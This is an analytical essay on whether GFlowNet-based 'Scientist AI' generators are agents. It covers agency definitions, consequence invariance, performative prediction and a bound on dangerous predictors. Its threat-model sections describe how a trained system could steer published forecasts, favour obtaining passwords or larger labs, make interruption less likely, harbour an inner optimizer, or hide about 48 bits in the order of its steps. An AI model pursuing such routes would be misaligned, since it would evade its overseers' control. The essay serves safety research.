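Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They wanted to exclude systems whose behavior suits a goal only by accident. For example, a rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so the mouse gets it 70 percent of the time by going right and 30 percent by going left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left.

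The formal version is a pair of tests on a choice V and a possible objective W:

1. The rule for making choice V responds to a change in how W comes about, even after an experimenter cuts off all of W's further effects.
2. The rule stops responding to that change if the experimenter cuts off all the effects of V.

The first test separates what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The mouse's position fails this test because the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects who gets the cheese. The second test checks that the system responds in order to have an influence.

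GFlowNet training passes both tests when V is the choice of steps and W is the score of the finished theory. If a programmer changes the scores and trains again, the policy changes, whether or not anyone uses the scores for something else. But if a program replaces every finished draft with a random one before scoring it, the steps no longer affect the score, so changing the scores no longer changes the policy.

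The result is different when W is something in the world, such as the immune cells in the protein dataset. If the cells' biology were different, the measurements would differ, and so would the scores and the trained policy. But the generator has no influence on the cells, so cutting off that influence would not change how the policy responds to them, and the second test fails. The training process is an agent with respect to the scores of draft theories but not with respect to the cells that the theories describe. This assumes that the scores come from a fixed dataset.

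Once frozen, the network no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change. Suppose a bug swaps two commands on the empty draft, so that "add a" stops and "stop" adds a. A trained two-claim generator with equal credit splitting would then propose the empty theory 45 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and would keep doing so until it was retrained. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning generally, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

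That conclusion may not apply to a generator built from a large language model, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a short-term route. Kenton and colleagues consider people clear examples of agents partly because we can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed. A language model can also read such a message and may change its behavior without further training.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, assuming that every agent maximizes expected utility. A GFlowNet satisfies their tests, but it is a sampler and doesn't maximize expected utility, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

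### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. To compute it, one chooses a set of decisions and a utility function. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, one finds the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent pursuit of the goal at every degree of competence, with no other assumptions built in. The score shows how much better the best of them predicts the system's decisions than a uniform guess does:

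MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, π* ranges over the most random policies, D is a decision given what the system can observe at that point, and n is the number of options. The expectation is over the system's own behavior. If the utility function is unknown, one also maximizes over a class of utility functions.

A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or log 2, which is the highest possible score for a single two-way decision.

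We can fit the two-claim generator into this format by giving it two decisions. The first has three options (add a, add b or stop) and the second has two (add the remaining claim or stop). If the generator stops at the first decision, the second has no effect. A uniform policy then proposes the empty theory one third of the time, each single claim one sixth of the time, and both claims one third of the time.

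Allow any utility function over finished theories. One of them makes the predicted policy identical to the GFlowNet's, because a GFlowNet solves exactly the kind of entropy-regularized problem that produces these most random policies. The best prediction is therefore perfect, and the score is

0.1 log(0.1/0.333) + 0.4 log(0.2/0.167) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.333) = 0.155

A perfect prediction scores this low because the predicted behavior is close to random. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.155 nats per theory, an observer would need to see about 15 theories to reach odds of ten to one in favor of the goal-directed policy.

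A deterministic maximizer that always adds a, then b, can get the highest possible score, log 6 (about 1.79), but only if the utility function makes its policy uniquely optimal, for example by slightly favoring adding a first. If utility depends only on the finished theory, both orders are equally good, so the best prediction gives each the same probability and the score drops to log 3 (about 1.10).

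Raising the rewards to a power moves the GFlowNet toward that value:

| Generator | Share of proposals with both claims | MEG over finished theories |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice of steps | 33% | 0 |
| GFlowNet, power 1 | 50% | 0.16 |
| GFlowNet, power 2 | 74% | 0.43 |
| GFlowNet, power 4 | 95% | 0.89 |
| GFlowNet, power 8 | 99.9% | 1.09 |
| Always both claims | 100% | 1.10 |

Matching can score low or high on MEG, which measures how far behavior is from random. With rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 2, a perfectly trained GFlowNet behaves exactly like the uniform policy and scores zero. With rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5,000, it scores 1.09, about as much as the maximizer, although it is still sampling from the correct posterior. Its score is high because strong evidence makes sampling from that posterior very far from random.

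More basically, MacDermott and colleagues warn that with a rich enough class of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. They conclude that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. A finished theory is the generator's own output, so all the scores in the table are uninformative in the same way.

Scores for variables in the world are more informative. The score is always zero for anything the generator can't affect, such as protein levels that researchers have already measured in cells. For outcomes it can affect, another theorem in the same paper shows that if the generator affects the world only through the finished theory, its score for any outcome can't exceed its score for the theory itself.

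Suppose a simple guardrail draws one theory and blocks an action if that theory is {a}, the one that predicts harm. The GFlowNet causes a block 20 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for uniform steps. Its score for blocking is only 0.004, while a generator that always proposes {a} scores 1.79.

But a generator that never proposes {a}, and so lets every harmful action through, scores only 0.18. A generator choosing steps at random would avoid {a} five times out of six, so avoiding it every time is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the optimal policy's score for reaching it fell. A system can therefore score low and still have a dangerous disposition if the harmful outcome is easy to bring about.

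### Three samplers with the same output

Imagine three machines that propose theories for the two-claim example. One looks up the four probabilities in a table and draws a theory in a single step. Another is a perfectly trained GFlowNet.

The remaining machine runs a Markov chain. It keeps a current theory, and at each step it picks one of the claims at random and proposes adding it, or removing it if it is already there. It always accepts a change that doesn't lower the reward. Otherwise it accepts with probability equal to the new reward divided by the old, so it accepts 40 percent of proposals to move from the theory with both claims to the one with only claim a. Over a long run, it spends 10, 20, 20 and 50 percent of its time on the four theories.

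A Markov chain needs no training, but it takes a lot of computation to produce each independent sample. Bengio and colleagues note in *GFlowNet Foundations* that it may therefore take less computation overall than a GFlowNet for someone who needs only one sample. Someone who receives well-spaced samples from each method couldn't tell which method produced which samples.

A definition based only on the choice of finished theory has to treat all three machines alike. The decision-theoretic definition treats them alike because none maximizes a utility over theories. LawZero's criterion for goal-directedness also does, because none favors a theory beyond its posterior weight.

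MEG gives them different scores, but the differences come from how we divide the behavior into decisions. The table machine makes one decision among four options and scores 0.166, slightly more than the GFlowNet's 0.155. The Markov chain makes a new two-way decision at every step, and each one we count raises its maximum possible score by log 2.

Kenton and colleagues' definition singles out the GFlowNet, because its training adapts to what its steps actually do. The table machine would not adapt even if someone ran its setup program again, because that program computes the probabilities from the scores without checking what the draws produce. The Markov chain is more like a thermostat, which Kenton and colleagues also discuss. It responds to new scores without retraining because it reads them as inputs, but its rule for accepting a change stays the same.

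A definition can reasonably separate machines with identical output if the difference between them predicts what they would do in other circumstances. This difference does so while the GFlowNet is still training. Once training stops, a perfect GFlowNet poses no more risk than the table machine, because both produce the same theories equally often. Real GFlowNets make errors that might not be random, but nonrandom errors are a problem of inner optimizers and have little to do with choosing steps.

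Even this distinction depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues observe that a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. By the same reasoning, the table machine together with its programmer is an agent, because the programmer would notice and fix a faulty printout, and GFlowNet training automates part of the programmer's job.

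### Steps that direct a computation

The boundary also matters for the distinction in *GFlowNet Foundations* between internal actions, which control an agent's own computation, and actions on the outside world. Bengio and colleagues compare internal actions to *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much weight a neural network gives each part of its input. Together, internal actions make up the agent's machinery for inference.

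This description assumes that the actions are internal to some agent. When a person decides whether to take an umbrella, the reasoning steps belong to the person, and we don't usually treat the reasoning as a second agent. The Scientist AI proposal keeps the inference process and tries to remove the agent around it. This idea is coherent, but it means that whether the generator is an agent depends on what surrounds it.

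The same GFlowNet can be used in either way. *GFlowNet Foundations* also describes *active learning*, in which a generator proposes DNA sequences or small proteins, a laboratory measures some of them, and the results improve the score for the next round. Bengio and colleagues write that the sampler then actively explores the environment. Adding a letter to a DNA sequence is still an internal action, but submitting the finished sequence has an external effect because a laboratory then makes the molecule.

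Individual steps can also affect the world outside the program. When the language model that Hu and colleagues trained on arithmetic called a calculator mid-solution, the effect was known and stayed inside the program. But a step that searched the web or ran code on another computer would act on the environment, even if its only purpose was to improve a draft. In LawZero's terms, each such tool adds an affordance. To check whether a generator's actions are internal, we have to look at everything it is connected to, because the training loss is the same in every case.

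### Is the line too sharp?

In a forum discussion of the 2025 proposal, raymond d objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. Bengio and colleagues had used a chess program as an example of a system with goals and an ordinary classifier as an example of one without. But someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. On this view, it would differ from a chess-playing agent only in whether its outputs were called "moves" or "classifications". Almost any system looks non-agentic from some perspective, as when a language model is described as "merely" predicting the next token.

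The objection applies to the theory generator, which we can describe as either a sampler or a policy. The 2025 proposal calls a GFlowNet "a stochastic policy or generative model".

One participant, who stressed that the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than their own, proposed a spectrum instead of a line. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if its signal depends on outcomes, and the risk rises with longer delays before those outcomes, a tighter feedback loop with the world, and more of the world between the system and the outcome. A system trained over years to raise a company's share price would be near the top of this spectrum. Today's reinforcement learning on language models is much lower. At the bottom are systems whose training signal depends directly on their outputs, with almost no delay in feedback.

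A GFlowNet trained on a fixed dataset is near the bottom of the scale of agency, because its score depends directly on its output, with nothing in the outside world in between. It is not at the very bottom, because training assigns credit for that score to the earlier steps that built the output. There are perhaps 17 such steps for a causal graph, one per arrow, and far more for a theory written in sentences.

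In response, raymond d agreed that agency is a spectrum and that the proposals probably push away from it, but thought agents were more likely to emerge than the reply suggested. People can build some kind of agent by accident if a question-answering system's outputs affect the world in a regular way, even with no feedback loop. Any system that learns to predict agents also learns how agents achieve their goals. Another commenter pointed out that if agency makes a system more capable, a less agentic design may need more computing power to match it, and the extra computing power might bring some agency back.

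The discussion also produced a useful answer to the claim that acting on a system's outputs makes the system an agent. A powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. Its outputs therefore have to depend on how people plan to respond. A system that answers according to a criterion such as truth gives the same answer however people plan to use it, except when a prediction affects whether it comes true. This distinction is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, and it classifies DAG-GFlowNet as a non-agent because its graphs would be the same whether biologists planned to publish them, ignore them or use them to design a drug.

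That answer also applies to the chess example. The network that rates moves in a classifier might be identical to the one inside a chess program, so raymond d is right that no feature of the network separates the two. They differ in the larger system. A program that plays the top-rated move on a real board influences the game, while a classifier that annotates old games doesn't. Whether a theory generator is an agent in the world also depends on the larger system, not just the network.

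### Agent over drafts, agent in the world

Whether the generator counts as an agent acting on draft theories depends on the definition, but the definitions largely agree on whether it counts as an agent acting on the world. The table assumes a well-trained GFlowNet with a power of 1 and a score computed from fixed data.

| Definition | Over draft theories | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Makes choices but maximizes no utility over theories | No |
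| LawZero's three pillars | Few affordances and no preference beyond the posterior | No |
| Intentional stance | Yes, where the ascription helps prediction | No, since goals for the world add nothing to the prediction |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes for the training process, usually not for the frozen network | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.16 of a possible 1.79 nats in the two-claim example | Zero without influence, and at most 0.16 with it |

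The generator clearly counts as an agent acting on draft theories only under the intentional stance and Kenton and colleagues' definition, and that definition usually requires us to include the generator's training as part of the system. Its agency is as minimal as a tic-tac-toe program's and is limited to a small space whose rules the programmer wrote.

Choosing its steps is not enough to make the generator an agent in the world under any definition. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, it would be one only if its proposals could raise its score by changing something outside the draft. Under LawZero's, it would need a preference for some state of the environment and the affordances to act on that preference.

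## Can training reward the generator for effects in the outside world?

DAG-GFlowNet can't raise its score by changing anything outside the draft, because the score comes from a prior and a fixed table of measurements. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues treat this isolation as a key difference from reinforcement learning. A reward-maximizing agent changes the world to increase its reward, while training a Scientist AI changes only the network's parameters. Bengio and colleagues argue that even if developers used reinforcement learning to tune the training settings, each run would still take place inside the computer on fixed data.

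Suppose a proposed theory persuades a government to spend more on genetics. If the score comes from a fixed table, this effect can't change the score, so training can't make persuasive theories more common. If the score came from the size of the research budget instead, the effect would change the score, and the same network, trained with the same loss, would learn to influence governments.

Bengio and colleagues accept that confining training to a computer isn't enough, because reinforcement learning agents can also learn in simulations. They also rely on the system considering many hypotheses at once, having no memory between queries, and answering questions of every kind instead of only searching for actions that reach a goal. They concede that asking it for plans could bring back some of the risk, because sampling likely plans might resemble maximizing a reward.

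### Consequence invariance

In LawZero's 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn the idea into a requirement called *consequence invariance*. Stated informally, the requirement forbids any training signal that favors a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of people using its answers. It applies to the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. The Predictor may still forecast the consequences of its answers, and training may penalize forecasts that differ from the posterior.

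The formal version relies on shuffling the future. It counts the dataset, anything that could have caused the data, and all candidate causal models as past variables. The remaining variables are future ones, including the system's own published predictions. A shuffle, σ, exchanges possible futures while leaving the past alone and preserving all prior probabilities. For tomorrow's toss of a fair coin, σ could exchange heads and tails. Invariance then means:

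- For a predictor Q, the answer to a shuffled question equals the original answer: Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).
- For an objective J, a predictor and its shuffled version get the same score: J(Q) = J(σQ).
- For a training process, an update from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the update between their shuffled versions.

An invariant predictor must give heads and tails 50 percent each. A predictor that gives heads 60 percent and one that gives tails 60 percent have equally large errors, so an invariant objective must score them equally. If developers add a bonus for forecasts that lead customers to bet on heads, the predictor that favors heads scores better and the objective is no longer invariant.

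Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is invariant. The shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data, so an event and its shuffled version have the same probability given the data. They require invariance only of the objective and the training process, not of a partly trained Predictor, because a randomly initialized network makes lopsided errors. They use that invariance to support their bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor.

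The formal test does not apply to a preference between two outcomes if past data make one more likely than the other, because no shuffle can exchange them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that invariance is hard to verify from a system's behavior, and they leave the exact relation between the informal and formal versions to future work.

### Applying the requirement to a generator

The definition applies to a function that returns probabilities. It covers the Explainer only indirectly, because Bengio and colleagues use Q for the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues require neutrality only of the estimator, because the estimator evaluates what the generator proposes.

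Still, we can infer that invariance in a GFlowNet would require equal rewards for a theory T and its shuffled version σT. A reward equal to prior times likelihood meets this condition automatically, by the same reasoning as for the posterior. The condition is trivial for a causal graph because causal models count as past variables, so no shuffle changes them. It matters only for proposals that include statements about the future.

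The backward policy would also have to divide credit in the same way for T and σT, and the choice of training paths would have to be neutral. Developers could easily overlook the second condition, for example by scoring every theory by prior times likelihood but filling the store of past paths with theories that users liked. In principle, a GFlowNet trained on enough paths reaches the same solution whatever their source, but Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment showed that the examples in the store strongly affect what it learns in practice. User approval could therefore shape the generator without being part of the reward.

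A simpler check is to ask whether training would still produce the same network if the dataset, the prior and the random seed stayed fixed but the world had responded differently to everything the generator proposed. If it would, no actual consequence of those proposals has influenced training. But this replay test does not detect predicted consequences. A score that included a sales forecast for each theory would pass, although LawZero's informal rule excludes it.

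### Five sources of reward

Both questions apply to any source of reward that a developer might use:

| Source of the score | Do actual effects change the score during training? | Does it measure predicted effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior times likelihood on fixed data | No | No |
| Learned estimator, trained on fixed data | No | Only if developers ask about them |
| Human ratings | Yes, if people rate as training goes on | Yes, if a model predicts the ratings |
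| Expected information gain | No, if outcomes are simulated | Yes |
| Success at tasks with tools | Yes | No, it measures actual effects |

When the reward is a theory's prior times its likelihood, an effect in the outside world could raise the theory's score only by changing the data file or the scoring program. A generator that can only add arrows to a graph can't change either.

A *learned estimator* complicates this, because the generator can influence its own scorer. In LawZero's design, the Explainer's proposals help determine what the Predictor learns. This loop stays inside the computer, but it could still let forecasts distort beliefs about the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective into one part that trains explanations on past data and another that trains forecasts while holding those explanations fixed. A penalty for a poor forecast of next year's flu season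 then can't change the system's account of last year's. They haven't yet established whether this split satisfies the formal definition.

Training can reward the generator for effects in the outside world if developers update the estimator using customers' reactions, or use it to estimate whether people will like a theory instead of whether the theory is true. A generator can also exploit errors in a frozen estimator, but it can do so without affecting anyone.

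*Human ratings* make the reward depend directly on the outside world, because they reflect a theory's effect on a person. If people rate theories during training, their ratings can reward flattery, as they can with a chatbot. Developers can instead collect ratings in advance and train a reward model on them. This passes the replay test, but the model's score still predicts how people would react.

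LawZero's approach to text suggests another way to use ratings. Developers could add a record such as "reviewer 12 called this theory convincing" to the dataset, as a fact to be explained. The rating would then be evidence about the reviewer, and perhaps about the theory, but training would not reward the generator for receiving a good one.

### When success at a task sets the reward

*SkillFlow*, from May 2026, trains an agent system with a GFlowNet objective and rewards it for completing tasks. A supervisor, a language model with nine billion parameters, directs a second model called the executor. On each turn, the supervisor writes out some reasoning and then consults a skill, instructs the executor, or accepts the current answer. The executor, whose weights are frozen, carries out the instruction and returns the result, which becomes part of the history the supervisor reads on the next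 turn.

The program scores the run only at the end, by how well it completed the task. It adds a small constant so that even failures have a positive reward, then applies a version of trajectory balance that divides the residual by the number of turns. The skills are short written tips kept in a library. When the loss stops falling, the program removes weak tips, revises those that help only in some contexts, and writes new ones by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

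The system did better than three reinforcement learning algorithms on all 14 benchmarks. Four of them required it to act over several turns. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Untrained model | GRPO | *SkillFlow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (buying items in a simulated shop) | 32.0 | 82.0 | 93.8 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 48.3 | 82.8 | 96.1 |
| SWE-bench (fixing faults in real software) | 17.2 | 40.6 | 52.3 |
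| ScienceWorld (simulated school science) | 25.8 | 39.1 | 57.8 |

The loss may not explain the whole gap, because the method also uses flow estimates to decide which skills to change. The supervisor also does not sample exactly in proportion to reward. Each history has only one possible predecessor, so an ordinary backward policy would give every step a probability of 1. *SkillFlow* instead trains a model to estimate how likely each action was, given its result. At zero loss, the probability of a course of action is therefore proportional to a power of its reward, multiplied by these estimates.

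Whether training produces agency depends on how the supervisor can raise its score, which here means getting the right item bought or making a program pass its tests. If the shop worked differently, different actions would lead to a purchase, and training would adapt to them. By Kenton and colleagues' tests, the training process is therefore an agent with respect to the state of the shop. It also clearly violates LawZero's requirement, because actual consequences determine the reward.

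Yet the loss has the same basic form as one that trains a generator of causal graphs, so the balance objective alone doesn't determine whether a system is an agent in the world. The experiments measured success, variety and cost. They didn't test whether the supervisor would gather resources or resist being stopped, so they don't show that such agents are dangerous.

### The experiment generator

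The hardest case to classify comes from the Scientist AI proposal itself. Scientists have to choose experiments as well as theories, and there are too many possible experiments to list. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed training another GFlowNet to generate experiments, favoring those with a high *expected information gain*. This is the amount by which an experiment's result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. For an experiment e with outcome o, it is

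gain(e) = E[ log( P(o | T, e) / P(o | e) ) ]

averaged over theories T drawn from the posterior and the outcomes they predict.

In the two-claim example, claim a has a 70 percent chance of being true. An experiment that settles claim a has a log ratio of log(1/0.7), or 0.36, if the claim is true, and log(1/0.3), or 1.20, if it is false, so its average gain is 0.61 nats. An experiment that reveals only whether both claims are true has two equally likely results and a gain of 0.69 nats, so the generator would propose it slightly more often.

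With realistic theories, this average would take too long to compute for every candidate. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate it from simulations. The program would draw an experiment from an exploratory version of the generator, draw a theory from the posterior, simulate the outcome, and use the log ratio as a training target. People would run the chosen experiments, and a guardrail would reject dangerous or unethical ones.

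Small versions of this idea already work. *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* (2025) trains a GFlowNet to choose molecules for testing, with a reward that combines information gain and properties expected of a useful drug. The GFlowNet generates molecules directly and found high-reward ones faster than the standard methods in spaces of billions of compounds.

The 2025 plan passes the replay test, because every outcome used in training is simulated. But the score measures what people would learn if they ran the experiment, which is a predicted consequence of proposing it. If LawZero's informal rule applied to experiment generators, it would therefore exclude the plan.

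The formal definition gives the opposite answer. Information gain depends on how well the possible outcomes separate the theories, not on which outcome occurs, so exchanging equally likely futures leaves it unchanged. A reward for information gain is therefore invariant, even though it favors futures in which somebody has settled the question. The shuffles can detect a preference for a coin landing heads, but they can't detect a preference for learning how it landed.

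Such a preference can be dangerous because information gain includes no penalty for harm. Releasing a modified virus in a city might reveal more about how it spreads than any laboratory study. Bengio and colleagues also recognize that a system could tamper with its sources of information, so they propose excluding tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans. These safeguards help only if people specify the permitted experiments well and the guardrail detects the harmful ones.

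Since simulations can be wrong, developers might take the shortcut of training the gain estimator on how much past experiments actually revealed. This would make the problem worse, as proposals' actual effects would then determine the reward. For example, a proposal could score higher because it led laboratory staff to skip a safety check and get cleaner data.

### Does the system have a drive to resolve uncertainty?

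LawZero's more recent overview seems to reject this plan. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to resolve the uncertainty by intervening in the world. They add that a user has no way to instill one.

The two positions are compatible if the experiment generator is a separate tool and people decide what to do with its proposals. Training would then not reward the estimator for obtaining new data. The claim about users is harder to defend. Anyone who can ask the estimator how likely each result is under each theory can calculate the information gain, and could train a generator on it using the 2025 recipe. The overview proposes restricting public access by blocking questions about how agents behave and queries likely to cause significant harm, but this would not block most questions about laboratory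 results.

So the statement describes the estimator better than it describes the systems people could build with it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into the surrounding software, where people can inspect it. They also want success for any learned component that chooses tool calls to mean a closer approximation to the current posterior. An experiment generator doesn't fit that definition of success, because its purpose is to obtain new data that will change the posterior.

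### How consequences can return between training runs

A dataset stays fixed only for one training run. If a generator proposes that gene A controls gene B and laboratories follow up, the next dataset will contain many more measurements of A and B, partly because of that proposal.

Bengio and colleagues allow such observations into later datasets as ordinary records. They argue that each training run gives no reward for influencing what people collect next, because it uses data that already exist. Their model also includes variables that indicate which facts were recorded, so the posterior can take into account why laboratories measured A and B more often than C.

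This answer is convincing as long as nobody selects generators by what happens between runs. It is less convincing if developers start each new generator from the previous one's weights and abandon the lines of generators that perform badly. A line could then survive because its earlier proposals had made the later data easier to explain. The 2026 paper also assumes that nobody has deliberately chosen data to steer the system, and does not address such attacks.

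*Choosing checkpoints*, which are saved versions of a network, can have the same effect within a single project. A company might test ten checkpoints with customers and keep the most popular. LawZero's rule forbids this. It also forbids keeping the checkpoint with the smallest errors on events after release, because a system can reduce its errors by making the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues require developers to compare checkpoints using only the fixed data.

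One such choice, picking the best of ten, can make a trait at most ten times as likely as picking at random would. But after twelve monthly rounds, each starting from the last winner, a particular sequence of changes could be up to a trillion times as likely. Developers have a good reason to test on new events, because success on old data may not carry over. But they could get much of the same benefit from measurements made before release and kept out of training.

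### Predictions that alter what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it describes, an effect known as *performative prediction*. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing, but if a respected system publishes a forecast above 50 percent, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 percent. A forecast of 5 percent or 90 percent would then be correct if published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice may determine whether the bank survives.

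In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the answer. The answer here is 5 percent, but it can mislead when people see it and react. Their 2026 design treats publication as an intervention. The Predictor learns to predict what would happen if the system published 5 percent, or 90 percent, and no training signal flows back from the published answer. Separate software then looks for a forecast that would remain correct once published. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people have audited, and it may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, which for the bank is 5 percent.

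Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could instead choose without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least definite forecast about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50 percent, the system would publish 90 percent and start the bank run. Ignoring consequences is sensible in training but can be a poor way to decide what to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues also note that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

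Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show how much a Predictor could steer events without consequence invariance. At each step, a marker moves left or right. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25 and 75 percent that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is correct, so the Predictor could steer the marker without making an error.

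The relevant shuffle exchanges left and right. If an invariant Predictor forecasts 70 percent at position +1, it must forecast 30 percent at −1. It therefore can't steer the marker toward +3 from both sides, because that would take high forecasts at both positions. But it can steer toward zero, because the pulls from left and right mirror each other, an exception that Bengio and colleagues point out. As with the reward for information gain, the shuffle leaves the target in place.

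A theory generator scored on past data is less exposed to this problem. Its theory about the bank might start a run, but the run can't change the records used to score the theory.

### Partial theories with many options

Bengio and colleagues cite arguments that goal-directed systems tend to seek power, including *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Turner and colleagues. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. For example, an agent might choose between a dead end with one final state and a corridor that leads to three. If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same distribution, the corridor leads to the highest reward, and is therefore the optimal choice, for three quarters of the reward functions. If the dead end represents being switched off, avoiding it is optimal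 for most reward functions.

GFlowNets have a similar tendency, because the flow through a partial theory adds up the rewards of the theories it can lead to. Suppose the dead end leads to one theory with reward 4, and the corridor leads to three theories with reward 2 each. A maximizer goes to the dead end, but a GFlowNet favors the corridor, which has more options, and takes it 60 percent of the time because 6 of the 10 units of reward lie that way.

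But adding a claim that leaves many good theories within reach gives the generator no power over people, who can still do everything they could before. The generator also can't keep anything it gains, because the next run starts from an empty draft. Its stop action only finishes a theory, and the graph does not include an operator turning off the computer. Nothing in the reward favors steps that would prevent a shutdown.

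This changes when the points in the graph stand for things in the world. In a system like *SkillFlow*, a supervisor that has already obtained a password might be able to complete more tasks, so more flow would pass through histories in which it has one. The skill library could then carry a tip for obtaining passwords over to later tasks. An experiment generator might favor plans that begin by gaining control of a larger laboratory, because that makes many informative experiments possible. If developers scored interrupted runs as failures, training would also favor any available actions that made interruption less likely.

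## Could the generator acquire goals anyway, and would a separate checker contain them?

Training can produce a goal other than the one rewarded. For example, a video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level. So even if the score is computed from fixed data, the trained network could still have a goal of its own.

Safety researchers worry most about one version of this problem, an *inner optimizer*, which is a search process with its own objective that arises inside a trained network. Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019. A generator of causal graphs might well benefit from learning to search. Adding a lookahead search to a trained GFlowNet improved its samples, so training might also favor a network that internally tries out several continuations before it adds an arrow.

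Such a search needs a criterion for a good continuation. If the criterion is the score of the finished graph, the search is just a way of doing what the generator was trained to do. But another criterion, such as how readily biologists would accept the graph, might lead to the same arrows throughout training. The loss would be equally low under either criterion, and the difference would appear only later, on data where the two lead to different arrows.

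### The argument from a single optimum

Bengio's group answered this worry in 2025 by pointing out that the training objective has only one optimum. Every consistent question has exactly one correct posterior probability, so a perfectly trained network cannot adjust its answers to suit a hidden aim. The weights could still contain an inner optimizer, but its answers would be the same correct probabilities.

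The group noted one exception, for questions that assume something impossible. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. The group proposed rejecting these contradictory questions.

It also considered theories that contain hidden instructions. Adding ten bits of instructions makes a theory 1,024 times less probable under the prior. But this penalty applies to the text of a theory, while an inner optimizer would be in the network's weights, whose complexity the reward doesn't measure. The group's other argument does apply to the weights. A network of limited size that uses capacity for long-term plans has less left for accurate predictions. This pressure presumably weakens as networks grow.

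The single-optimum argument only partly applies to a GFlowNet. Zero loss on every path fixes the distribution of finished theories, but if training also adjusts the backward policy, it doesn't fix the order in which the generator adds the arrows. There are 17! ways to order 17 arrows, so the order could carry up to 48 bits, enough for six characters of text, without affecting the loss. This matters only if something reads the order. A program can remove this information by sorting the arrows before it passes the graph on.

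Imperfect training leaves more room for the generator to acquire goals. Suppose the two-claim generator proposes {a} 10 percent of the time and {b} 30 percent, when each should be 20 percent. With Z at its correct value, the average trajectory-balance loss over its own proposals is 0.097. A generator that proposes {a} 30 percent of the time and {b} 10 percent has the same loss.

The loss limits the size of the errors but not their direction. If only {a} predicts that an action does harm, one generator assigns a 10 percent chance of harm and the other assigns 30 percent. A guardrail with a 15 percent limit would allow the action under the first generator and block it under the second.

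A critic of the 2025 proposal asked on an AI safety forum how anyone would know that training had reached the global optimum and not a distant local one that was nearly as good. In 2025, Bengio's group relied on error estimates and guardrails to handle imperfect networks. The 2026 safety paper addresses such networks directly.

### A bound for imperfect predictors

Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and limit how far the deployed system may raise the event's *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), compared with a system that never answers. Suppose the event has a 0.1 percent chance under the system that never answers, and the limit is log 2. A predictor is then dangerous if deploying it raises the chance above about 0.2 percent. The chance after deployment assumes a guardrail is in place, but the guardrail relies on the predictor's own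 estimates of harm.

Next they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, when the networks have random starting weights.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band.

The theorem is

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof starts from the fact that the network is in some band at every step of training. Within that band, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad times the fraction of random networks there that are dangerous. That fraction is at most R_shell, so the chance is at most C_bad × R_shell. This limit holds in every band, so it also holds for the overall chance, which is an average over bands. If at most one random network in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by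 at most 1,000, the overall chance of a dangerous network is at most one in 1,000.

Dangerous errors aren't rare on a single question. The two faulty generators had the same loss, and one of them understated the harm. The argument therefore covers only harms that require many errors to coincide.

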